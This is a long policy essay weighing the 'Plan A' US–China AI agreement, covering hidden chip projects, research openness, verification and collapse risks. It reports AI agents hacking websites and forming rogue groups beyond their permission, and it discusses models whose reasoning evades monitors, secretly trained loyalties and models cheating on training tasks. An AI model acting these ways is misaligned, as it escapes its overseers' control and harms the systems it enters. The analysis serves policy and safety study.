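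Governments already lose track of large numbers of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and says its findings are almost certainly an undercount. Public sources would not be enough to find the missing chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 systems but estimates that they make up only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

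These figures probably overstate what a hidden project could keep. A smuggler only has to get past export officials, and the chips may then run in an ordinary Chinese datacentre, where an inspector with a right of entry could find them.

The AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One of the plan's authors said in the discussion of *AI 2040* that the scenario's hidden project has about 500,000, or 0.25%. The group's median estimate was about 1.5 million, but it did not account for the chance of detection.

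The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- China starts diverting chips one year before the agreement. A government that began earlier might hide more.
- The United States carries out its side of the plan competently.
- The diversion succeeds if the United States gets no *unambiguous* evidence of it. American officials might still have strong suspicions and act on them.
- The share applies to the start of the agreement. It would shrink as both countries built more monitored chips.

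The world total is a forecast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier work by the same group, projected 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, growing 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 225 million by December 2028, close to the figure in the newer scenario. If the world built fewer chips, a hidden project with the same percentage of them would be smaller.

Even 500,000 H100-equivalents is a lot of computing power. The leading AI supercomputers of 2025 had somewhat more than 100,000 chips and used as much electricity as a medium-sized city. A government would have to hide the power supply and cooling as well as the chips, or spread them over many sites. It would also have to keep the chips working. One commenter on *AI 2040* believes that most such chips break after about five years of use, which would badly hurt a project that needed more than a decade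 and could not buy replacements. The commenter gives no evidence for this, and a careful owner might run the chips more gently to make them last longer.

### Why the hidden project would be slow

Another reader of *AI 2040* found the timetable baffling. In the scenario, the pause takes hold in 2030, and an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence in 2031. By the reader's calculation, the hidden project reaches superintelligence around 2044. The reader asked why it would need more than ten years to do one year's work when it can read nearly all the research that is still legal.

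The author answered by comparing amounts of compute. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, so legal research as a whole would have 200 times as much compute as the hidden project. A reply in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* instead compares the hidden project with the leading laboratories before the agreement, which had about 30 times as much compute. This comparison fits the reader's question better, because those laboratories are the ones that would have finished in a year.

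*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that rule, a hidden project with one-thirtieth of the compute would take about 11 times as long, so a year's work would take about 11 years. The rule is only an estimate, and the AI Futures Project's full model has many more inputs. If compute mattered less than the rule assumes, the hidden project would finish sooner.

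The AI Futures Project gives the hidden project about a 10% chance of building AI at the level of top human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it. The project would also find it hard to use such models from the legal datacentres as researchers, because monitors there would watch for forbidden research.

Commenters also disagree about whether either government would try to run a hidden project. One commenter on *AI 2040* thinks that governments frightened enough to sign would be too frightened to cheat, and puts the chance that spies would expose a hidden project at more than 70%. Another replies that fear would only lead the two states to agree on a lower ceiling, and that each could still gain by going a little above it.

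### What leaked methods would add

Suppose that the hidden project starts with 200 times less compute than legal research, and that legal research then becomes ten times as efficient. The hidden project discovers nothing itself and gets only what leaks. If the AI Futures Project's leak fractions apply to the logarithm of the gain, then

total disadvantage = C × G^(1 − f)

Here C is the difference in compute, G is the gain in efficiency, and f is the share that leaks. With total research transparency, for example, the result is 200 × 10^0.33, or about 430.

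| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Total disadvantage | In years, if efficiency triples each year | In years, if it grows 1.6-fold each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 430-fold | 5.5 | 12.9 |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 680-fold | 5.9 | 13.9 |
| Sealed programme | 14% | 1,450-fold | 6.6 | 15.5 |

The years show how long better methods alone would take to close each gap at the two rates, which are within the range of published estimates. They are not a forecast of when the hidden project would finish, because it would have to do its own research with far fewer chips.

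Opening the research instead of sealing it would save the hidden project about 1.1 years at the faster rate and 2.6 years at the slower one. The compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and at that pace openness would save it about 10 months. But few governments could run a sealed programme, so filtering is the more realistic alternative. Compared with filtering, openness would save only about five months at the faster rate and a year at the slower one.

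In this example, the number of hidden chips matters much more than the leaks. If China hid 0.1% of the world's compute and all research were public, it would have a disadvantage of about 1,070-fold. If it hid 1.4% and every laboratory were sealed, the disadvantage would be only about 260-fold. An agreement with open research and a very good search for chips would therefore protect better against hidden projects than one with sealed research and a poor search.

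These estimates depend on the tenfold gain in efficiency. The AI Futures Project hopes to slow algorithmic progress, but the commenter on *AI 2040* who imagined the dispute over an Indian dataset doubts that regulators could slow it by more than a factor of two. If efficiency would normally triple each year and regulation halved the pace of progress, ten years of the agreement would bring five years' progress, or a 243-fold gain. The hidden project would then become about 40 times as efficient under total openness but only about twice as efficient under a sealed programme. This 18-fold difference is larger than the 14-fold range in the estimate of hidden chips.

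The most important assumption is how much legal research will discover. Openness does no harm if there are no new discoveries to leak, but it could matter more than the number of hidden chips if discovery continues at anything like its normal pace.

A larger disadvantage for the hidden project does not always mean a safer world. If legal research stood still, the hidden project would be 200-fold behind. If legal research made a tenfold gain and was totally open, the hidden project would be 430-fold behind, but its chips would do 4.7 times as much as before. The gap is the right measure if the worry is that a rival will overpower the legal projects, but the risk of anyone building a system that nobody can control depends on how much the hidden project can do, which every leaked insight increases.

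The example overstates how much a hidden project would gain from reading about others' insights, because the project would find some of them itself, including some that a sealed laboratory had kept secret. Barnett found that half of a set of important innovations needed no more than eight H100s to develop, which suggests that this correction could be large. The example also treats progress as smooth, which could understate the benefit. One sudden discovery that worked on few chips would help a hidden project far more than the same total gain in small steps.

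### Keeping insights from the two governments

Secrecy would not necessarily keep an extremely efficient AI method from the most dangerous cheats. One commenter on *AI 2040* wants to restrict AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, with officials from each country constantly present in the other's laboratories. Another points out that both governments would then learn of any such method, and each could run it in secret.

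A hidden project could also use a published method to improve a model it had downloaded, which might take much less compute than training a new one. Some developers have already released the weights of capable models, and a limit on future training runs would not remove the copies people have made. The same discussion includes the objection that new techniques might make those models dangerous.

### Making progress hard to copy

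The AI Futures Project's main remedy is to let compute grow while regulators hold back new methods. Suppose raising the ceiling on capability took the equivalent of 10,000 times as much computing. The hidden project would gain nothing if that increase came entirely from chips, but it would become about 480 times as efficient if the increase came entirely from better methods and 67% leaked.

If new methods are unavoidable, regulators would favour those that are hard to copy, such as large training libraries, methods that need scale, and software designed together with particular hardware. Forethought suggests deliberately matching software to hardware so that leading methods would run very inefficiently on a hidden project's chips.

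Research from before 2024 gives some support for relying on scale, since Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains they measured grew with compute. But the hidden project in the scenario has several times the capacity of the largest machines of 2025. It could use most methods that worked at that scale, and would be unable to run only those that needed still more compute.

Openness might itself help slow algorithmic research, because companies have less reason to pay for discovering a simple method that competitors can copy at once. A commenter on *AI 2040* expects companies either to cut research or to turn to work that is useful only with their own data or hardware. One of the plan's authors calls the weaker incentive for algorithmic research "a feature, not a bug". But according to another commenter, letting researchers publish could attract talent and speed up discovery, as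 it did at DeepMind and the early OpenAI. Companies may also profit from being first, even if the lead is short. Regulators would therefore still have to do most of the slowing.

The remaining remedy is to ban a new *paradigm*, a fundamentally different way of building AI, before anyone finds it. A later ban could keep the method out of monitored datacentres but would not stop a hidden project from using it. In Plan A's story about continual learning, the two governments agree on a ban only after the results are public.

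An early ban would also need to cover small experiments. A commenter on *AI 2040* cites the AI researcher Steve Byrnes, who thinks the next paradigm will come from people who test ideas on toy models and publish them. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups and individuals could then train a superintelligence. Plan A mainly regulates the use of giant clusters, and it requires people to publish ideas. The commenter would therefore penalise researchers for passing on advanced methods, much as the United States has restricted military radar research since the Second World War. Kokotajlo replied that such a restriction would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks, though he was open to it if the political will existed and someone found a way to limit the harm.

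The case against such a strict ban is that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a writer defending the plan notes that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. The writer would worry more given a reason to expect Plan A to increase the effort put into finding one, and concedes that advances in neuroscience might make the search easier. This argument is reasonable for any one year but less reassuring over a decade, especially if millions of expert-level AI models can help.

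### Compute that could fuel a later race

Getting progress from chips creates a different danger. Davidson compares the growing stock of compute to dry tinder beside a fire. In Plan A, total compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement failed and developers used those chips for AI research, an intelligence explosion would go about 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

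Companies would have to publish even the algorithms that the governments banned, so banned but well-documented techniques would accumulate. A state that left the agreement could use them all at once, and any government that feared this would be tempted to leave and use them first.

A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* thinks the speeds are far too high because some experiments take a fixed time, however many chips are available. Making a year's progress in a day would require getting round nearly all such delays immediately. This is a strong objection to a 600-fold speed-up, but a 25-fold or even a tenfold speed-up would still leave governments very little time.

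The AI Futures Project also considers collapse much more likely than a successful hidden project. It puts the chance that the agreement dissolves or becomes badly degraded by 2040 at about 50%, and the chance that a hidden project reaches expert level undetected at about 10%. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites a similar figure from the same group, 48% within ten years. A degraded agreement need not lead to a race. Still, anyone judging total openness should probably give at least as much thought to what it would leave behind after a collapse as to what it would give a hidden project.

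Kokotajlo wants progress to be reversible, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, so the plan would destroy chips built after the deal if the deal collapsed. American datacentres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese datacentres would be in Canada, where the United States would have the same power over them.

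Davidson has three doubts about this. Detection might take days, by which time the cheat could have finished or smuggled out its weights. The cheat might also disable the shutdown system and defend the buildings. His greatest worry is that the injured government would decide not to act. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it could deter a government from enforcing the agreement, since that government would lose its own datacentres too. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

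China would have a particular reason to hesitate before carrying out its threat. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's working compute and China has 20%. Each country also keeps stored chips that the other cannot destroy. These are split roughly as they were before the agreement, ten to one in favour of the United States. If China carried out its threat, its disadvantage would therefore grow from about two to one to ten to one. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies.

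Davidson leans instead towards limiting chips first and letting methods improve slowly, though he is not sure which approach is safer. The governments could add compute later if they needed it, but they would find it very hard to give up datacentres they had already built. One drawback is that more of the progress would be in a form that hidden projects can copy. Another is that limiting chips would favour smaller models with more advanced designs, which are probably less safe than large models with readable reasoning. One of Plan A's authors counts a version that restricts compute among about five competitors to their plan.

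### Many developers instead of one leader

If the agreement collapsed after years of total openness, every serious developer would know nearly all the leading methods, and destroying chips would not remove that knowledge. One reader of *AI 2040* fears that dozens of laboratories might then build superintelligence, where previously only one company might have.

One of Plan A's authors responded to a related worry, that the United States would have used up its lead, by saying he expects lie detectors and better verification to make everyone confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists. That wouldn't help if the agreement failed earlier, for example in 2034. The AI Futures Project also sees the spread of capability as a benefit, because it wants several companies in several countries to reach similar levels so that none can dominate the rest. Davidson sees a danger for the United States,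 because China would have caught up in methods and possibly in chip technology, and its industrial strength might then let it win a renewed race. He wants versions of the plan that do more to preserve the present balance, although he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

A more drastic proposal in the *AI 2040* discussion is to destroy many existing chips at the start of the agreement, along with the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. Its proposer thinks that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, so there would be time to negotiate if the agreement collapsed. One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world with few other chips. The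 proposer answered that such a project would also have less to seize. Under Plan A, a secretly built AI could try to take over existing huge datacentres, robot factories and drones, whereas in a world that had dismantled its chip industry it would have to build them, and other governments would probably notice.

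## Whether open research leads to better rules

Plan A's authors favour open research, despite what it would give to hidden projects, because they think bad regulation is the greater danger. Regulators could approve a training method that makes models deceptive, ban a harmless one, or reach the right decision after every company has adopted the method. The case for openness as a remedy has four premises:

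1. Nobody can write good rules for AI research in advance.
2. The people who now hold the facts have an interest in what the rules say.
3. Outsiders with access would find errors that insiders miss.
4. Governments would act on what the outsiders found.

The more openness helps hidden projects, the more it must improve the rules to be worthwhile. Suppose filtered transparency would cut the chance of a successful hidden project from the authors' figure of 10% to 7%, and that such a project would be as bad as a serious failure of regulation. Openness would then be worth choosing only if it made a serious regulatory failure at least three percentage points less likely. It could easily do that if officials use the evidence from open research, but not if they ignore it.

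### Rules written before the facts are known

Under Plan A, the two governments would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to build yet, which algorithms to allow, and which safety research is worth the extra capability it brings. Some methods are hard to classify. For example, a new design might be more powerful because it learns from less data, but also easier to interpret.

Whether models' reasoning stays readable is a good test case for whether anyone could settle such questions beforehand. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only so much computation in one step, so it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. Human or automated monitors can read them too. If regulators in the spring of 2026 had required models to reason in English rather than neuralese, they would have banned designs that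 the four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report said at the time they were not using. In September, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

The imagined rule might not have settled whether Astra was legal. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to safety researchers, the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. A model could keep writing English while doing more of its reasoning outside the text.

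Ordinary progress can have a similar effect. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports on two rough indicators of how hard a model is to monitor: how well it solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how much it can control the content of its written reasoning. Models that predict text better, and some with altered architectures, did better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they wrote. OpenAI's researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. A ban on unusual architectures alone would not have addressed most of these causes.

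Some rules can still be written early. MIRI's draft bans training runs above a fixed number of calculations, and a government can decide in advance that companies must make a safety case before releasing a model. The first premise is therefore strongest for an agreement that lets training continue and leaves regulators to judge each new method.

It also gives governments a reason to be careful about openness. If nobody knows which policies will work, governments should prefer policies they can reverse, and they cannot unpublish research. They could start with filtered transparency and open the research later.

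### Who holds the facts

A government that wants to understand a new training method usually has to ask the company that invented it. If its officials are not allowed to share the details with independent experts, they have to rely on people whose income may depend on the answer they give.

Companies have recently been slow to share bad news. In September 2026 Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had broken into a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. OpenAI officials had known for weeks but "kept it under wraps", according to the Reuters report quoted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that there had been several groups of rogue agents, but that METR was allowed to investigate only one incident and had six days on the premises.

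Even people who favour disclosure may not disclose their own work. Constantin points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report losses of readable reasoning, yet a press report prompted the alarm about Astra's design.

But insiders also publish evidence that is unfavourable to their employers. OpenAI released the study of monitorability two months after the dispute over Astra, and many employees of frontier companies signed July's letter about automated research. Outsiders have interests too. A company gains when regulators restrict its competitors, and a campaign group may raise money more easily when the public is worried.

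Plan A considers an intermediate arrangement in which companies could read and audit each other's research without publishing it. Each company would have a good reason to report a competitor's recklessness. But Plan A predicts that they would all share a bias against industry-wide rules, and it doubts that governments would always choose the right outside experts.

The conflict of interest is a strong reason to let someone else see the evidence, but the evidence need not be made public. *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes giving the federal government regular, confidential access to information about the automation of AI research. The scheme would cover only a handful of developers and expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. IFP proposes that companies publish information about trends and risks in automated research, and that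 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation receive at least $84 million a year to develop its own expertise. Either plan would make officials less dependent on company staff without requiring companies to publish every training method.

### What outsiders would find

Only a small fraction of the people who could research how to prevent misalignment can study the newest models and the evidence about them. Plan A would let anyone who could pay for chip time do this research. METR's experience suggests that extra readers help, since colleagues who saw its evidence once it had been redacted raised points the first group had missed.

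Medicine has a longer record. In 2000 the American government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers can state what a trial will measure before they know the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had supported between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Registration was strongly associated with finding no benefit.

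A likely explanation is that researchers could previously look at their data and then choose a flattering outcome to emphasise. Better routine care for patients in both arms of the later trials may also explain some of the drop, because the study was a before-and-after comparison. The study did not measure whether regulators made better decisions.

A registry is a modest form of openness, because it can commit researchers to a plan without making them publish all their data. AI companies could also register their planned safety tests under filtered transparency, and auditors could check that the companies reported every result.

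### Whether governments would act

A regulator did respond to an outside analysis of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) pooled 42 trials, many of them found in an online register that the manufacturer had created to settle a lawsuit over another drug. Patients taking rosiglitazone had 43% higher odds of a heart attack than those in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%).

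The US Food and Drug Administration had received a similar analysis from the manufacturer the year before. The agency added a warning about heart attacks six months after the outsiders published theirs, and restricted the drug in 2010. Publication seems to have prompted the agency to act after it had not acted on the confidential data. But in 2013 it lifted most of the restrictions because a new review of a large trial had found no increase in heart attacks, so the outside analysis may have hastened a wrong decision.

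American politicians have responded to recent AI incidents mostly by asking questions. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September 2026, where METR's president said that policymakers need reliable information about what people have actually observed AI systems do (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Cotra, Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark were due to brief senators privately two weeks earlier, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

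The executive branch has gone further. The White House finalised a framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models before release, according to the law firm TLT (2026). Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent agency to vet models for safety.

However, shared facts have not produced agreement. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that witnesses at the September hearing described how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and that the senators then split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A doubts that more research would change many minds, arguing that people who are still unconcerned have already failed to learn from the available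 evidence.

That is too pessimistic about officials who have to choose between particular training methods. A senator may never change their mind about extinction risk but could still be persuaded that one method makes monitoring unreliable. Courts can also use public evidence when politicians do nothing. In late September an advocacy group sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face incident, seeking an order barring the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission.

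The fourth premise is weakest in China, where the public and the courts have far less power over the government. Séb Krier, a critic who works at an AI company, ridicules the idea that the Chinese public would see what its regulators were doing and why. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that anyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban and check the regulators' work. But a Chinese reader who found a mistake might have no safe way to publicise it. Openness could still help if American experts found the mistake and Washington raised it with Beijing, but better Chinese rules would then depend largely on diplomatic pressure.

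### The reward for risky research

Plan A also predicts that openness would change what companies choose to research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that AI projects now hoard their secrets for competitive reasons. Many researchers agree that readable reasoning helps safety, but each company has a reason to study designs that would make reasoning less readable, because a competitor might develop them first. If all research were public, a company could see whether anyone else was seriously pursuing such designs. It would also gain little from pursuing them itself, since it would lose some ability to monitor its models in return for an advantage that competitors could copy.

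An example with invented numbers shows how far this might work. Suppose a new method earns its inventor $100 million for every month that rivals lack it:

| Arrangement | Months before rivals catch up | Profit if the research cost $500 million | Profit if it cost $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open research | 3 | –$200 million | $200 million |
| Filtered transparency | 7 | $200 million | $600 million |
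| Sealed programme | 18 | $1.3 billion | $1.7 billion |

The three months under open research allow for the time a rival would need to train a new model. In this example, openness makes the expensive project unprofitable but not the cheap one. Cheap projects matter because many important innovations need few chips to develop, as Barnett found.

Filtering would preserve more of the reward for the research. According to the plan, a company that had begun work on neuralese might also try to convince its government that the method was less dangerous than it sounded. Under filtered transparency, auditors from both states could still stop the research by enforcing a ban, but the motive for it would remain. They would have to catch projects that companies might not have started if research were open.

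Neither open nor secret research would fully protect readable reasoning. If Pachocki is right that better text prediction alone makes models less dependent on written reasoning, companies could lose the ability to monitor their models even if no company pursues a risky new design. Regulators would then have to limit models' general capability or require better ways to monitor them.

### Many readers and few auditors

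A laboratory planning a forbidden training run can study a small team of auditors and learn what they usually check. According to Plan A, predicting what thousands of outsiders might look for in public records would be much harder. This matters most for runs that a company could argue were legal, because an overworked auditor might accept the company's explanation.

Suppose that 20 auditors each have a 10% chance of noticing a breach, while 1,000 outsiders each have a 0.5% chance. If they all work independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one auditor notices it (1 − 0.9²⁰) and a 99% chance that at least one outsider does (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). But if the outsiders all rely on a few similar AI models to search the records, they may miss the same things. If the 1,000 outsiders were only as good as ten independent ones, their chance would fall to about 5%.

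The auditors would also have more to read than outsiders, who would see only what fitted through the capped channel. A cheat could use the public log to see which files outsiders requested, but not what they did with the files after downloading them.

More readers would also send more complaints. In the imagined case of the overloaded American agency, academics write in about bias and persuasion as well as the suspicious Indian dataset. A quarter of the agency's staff joined because they worry that an ocean datacentre is harming fish. Rival companies might be the most expert readers, but they would have a reason to exaggerate.

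Filtered transparency could probably catch most large, clear breaches if both governments paid for enough auditors. The governments could rotate staff and hire specialists from universities or rival companies, although each new person would increase the risk of a leak. Openness would help more in disputed cases, because a wider range of experts could challenge a company's explanation.

Rules could also be less exact if many people read the research. A company could not easily defend itself by pointing to a loophole if competitors and independent researchers could see that the company was defeating the rule's purpose.

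### Loyalties hidden in a model

A developer could secretly train a model to favour a company, a political leader or a government. The model might behave normally until it handled an election or a military order. Plan A treats this as feasible because training already gives models their values and personalities, and a developer could leave part of the training out of its public account.

Under total research transparency, someone who suspected that a model had a hidden loyalty could search the training record for the code or data that produced it, then buy chip time and test the model. Users would also need to know that they were getting the same model, and a verifier could confirm this by comparing hashes.

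In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group argues that training code and data are far easier to audit than weights, which are still mostly unreadable numbers. But one of its members concedes in the discussion below the piece that most of the training data would be in the opaque database. People could audit that data only by using AI systems, which might share the loyalty or fail to recognise it.

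Another participant would rather have the weights for an audit today. Researchers have more techniques for examining a model directly, such as measuring its internal activity or tempting it to misbehave. Companies already try to remove training tasks that reward cheating, but their models still cheat. A third participant adds that reinforcement learning makes access to the weights more important, because the code and data may not show how a model will behave in new situations. Plan A would let outsiders run many such tests on the campus without removing the weights, but measuring a model's internal activity would be harder to allow because the activations would also be in the opaque database.

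Filtered transparency would protect the two governments from each other better than it would protect their citizens. Chinese auditors would search carefully for signs that an American model was secretly loyal to the US government, but they would have less reason to care if it favoured one American political party. American auditors might also overlook that bias if their own government shared it, and Chinese leaders might want similar freedom to bias models in China. The auditors could publish their findings on loyalties without disclosing much about training methods, but both governments would have to approve each report. Independent readers seem much harder to replace for detecting secret loyalties than for detecting large training runs.

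### Studies that companies might avoid

Openness could also discourage useful research. Plan A warns of "safety theatre", in which companies do work that makes them look responsible and avoid studies that might embarrass them. A company may hesitate to test whether its model lies or sabotages work if the public will see the results immediately. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see them.

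Outsiders would have access to the models, so they could run some of the missing studies. They could also see from the research log which tests a company had started and then dropped. But the company's own researchers often know best where a problem might be, and if they decide not to propose a test, there will be no record of it.

Regulators could require a basic set of tests and let independent researchers choose others, with the company paying for them. They might also delay publication of embarrassing results for three months, while letting auditors see them immediately. The delay would make companies less afraid of bad headlines, but it would also give them time to prepare excuses. Even if results never became public, a company would have some reason not to look for problems if it expected a regulator to punish it for a bad result.

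### No procedure for settling disagreements

If both governments have read the same research and still disagree, better evidence alone cannot settle what happens next. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic objects that Plan A would leave such decisions to bargaining power. In the scenario, a training practice is banned everywhere when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, generally agree that it is unsafe. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and sees little reason to expect wise decisions from such a system.

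Kokotajlo replies that the group debated how much structure to impose, thinks it made the best choice, and may work on a procedure later. He also invites better proposals.

The critic replies that the gap could stop governments from signing at all. They would be putting much of their economies at a rival's mercy to reduce a danger that might seem distant and uncertain. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show both sides that missiles are on the way, whereas under Plan A the warning might come from a panel of experts who often disagree.

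A tie-breaker would be hard to negotiate. The United States and China might each refuse to let other countries cast the deciding vote. Friedman adds that the parties would still have to trust the rules for classifying activities, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settled disputes.

Negotiators could avoid some deadlocks by agreeing in advance on a default. For example, a new training method could remain banned until both governments approved it. Either side could abuse this by blocking a harmless product to win trade concessions, but neither could start a dangerous training run by refusing to agree.

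Filtered transparency would need the same procedure. A smaller group of officials might compromise more easily in private, while public evidence would make it harder for them to trade away a serious safety concern. But leaders who had denounced a method in public might find it harder to back down.

### Evidence that leaders explain away

A good procedure can still fail if the people running it want a particular answer. In several of the possible failures that Plan A describes, the monitoring works but people misjudge what it finds. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, decision-makers underestimate the risks in safety cases because they want their projects to succeed, and a leader decides it is time to race ahead.

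Defenders could answer that a government that cheated would risk losing its chips. But a critic of the plan points out that such incentives work best for things inspectors can count, and do less to correct officials who sincerely persuade themselves that an ambiguous test result is harmless. The critic proposes that everyone who interprets the evidence adopt a code of conduct, including a commitment to tell the truth even when doing so is against their interests. Such a code might help conscientious officials, but self-deceived ones could believe they were following it.

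Mixed evidence makes it easier for people to deceive themselves. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that AI models may be getting safer but harder to monitor. An official who wants to approve a model can stress its good behaviour in tests, while one who wants to block it can stress how little of its reasoning anyone can see. Kokotajlo told the senators that the models in the Hugging Face incident had apparently received reasonable scores on alignment tests beforehand.

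The two governments could make excuses harder by agreeing on some responses before they see the evidence. For example, they might plant harmless violations in test runs and require training to stop for 90 days if the monitors caught fewer than 95% of them. An official who wanted to restart sooner would have to give written reasons. Under filtered transparency, auditors from both states could enforce the stop, but only open research would let outsiders compare the official's reasons with the full evidence.

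## What governments, companies and users would give up

If outsiders can read research to check an official's reasons, competitors can read it too. The United States and the leading companies would lose the most, because they have the best methods. Users would give up some privacy, because the monitoring needed to enforce an agreement would take place in the datacentres that process their questions.

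### How large the American lead is

Nobody can directly measure a lead in secret methods, so analysts take the best model that anyone can download, which is currently Chinese, and work out how long ago a proprietary American model was equally good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model is released.

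The lead in hacking looks longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier proprietary models on an index of cybersecurity skills. The comparison dates from October, before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the two estimates differ in date as well as subject. On general capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. IFP uses a lag of about eight months for Chinese and open-weight models, based on historical trends.

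All these estimates compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lead inside the laboratories could be longer.

The lead in chips is much larger. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, which is within the range of published estimates, a sevenfold advantage in chips would equal about 22 months of progress in methods. If both countries had the same methods and used their chips in the same way, Chinese models should be nearly two years behind.

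Chinese developers are three to eight months behind American ones. They must therefore be making up most of the difference, perhaps by using more efficient methods, distilling American models, renting chips abroad, or devoting more of their chips to training. National totals are also a poor guide to any one company's training runs. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that the American advantage comes far more from chips than from secret methods. Mertens and colleagues likewise found that compute explained most of the performance of the best models.

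Open research would give away methods but not chips. Even if the whole US lead of three to eight months came from methods, it would be equivalent to having only about 1.3 to 2.1 times as much compute. Plan A would also limit chips, and in its figures for 2040 the United States has less than twice China's working compute. The United States would probably lose more of its lead by accepting the limits on chips than by publishing its research.

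### The American choice between talking and preparing

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, wants the United States to talk to China about AI without signing anything. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, written just before the Beijing summit in May, gives two historical warnings. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely, after the others had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly violated it.

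R Street argues that AI faces both dangers because it has no measure comparable to naval tonnage and lawful research looks the same as forbidden research. R Street supports a crisis hotline, voluntary norms and discussion of military AI, but warns that summits can turn dialogue into binding commitments. It also objects to the Treasury leading the talks, arguing that finance officials should have little role in setting technical norms.

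The argument is strong for research but weaker for chips, because inspectors can count chips. Harack and colleagues are also hopeful about verifying rules for datacentres. The Soviet case is weak evidence against a verified agreement, since the 1972 convention provided for no inspections. Japan's departure is harder to answer, because even a perfectly verifiable agreement can leave the side that complied worse prepared when the other withdraws.

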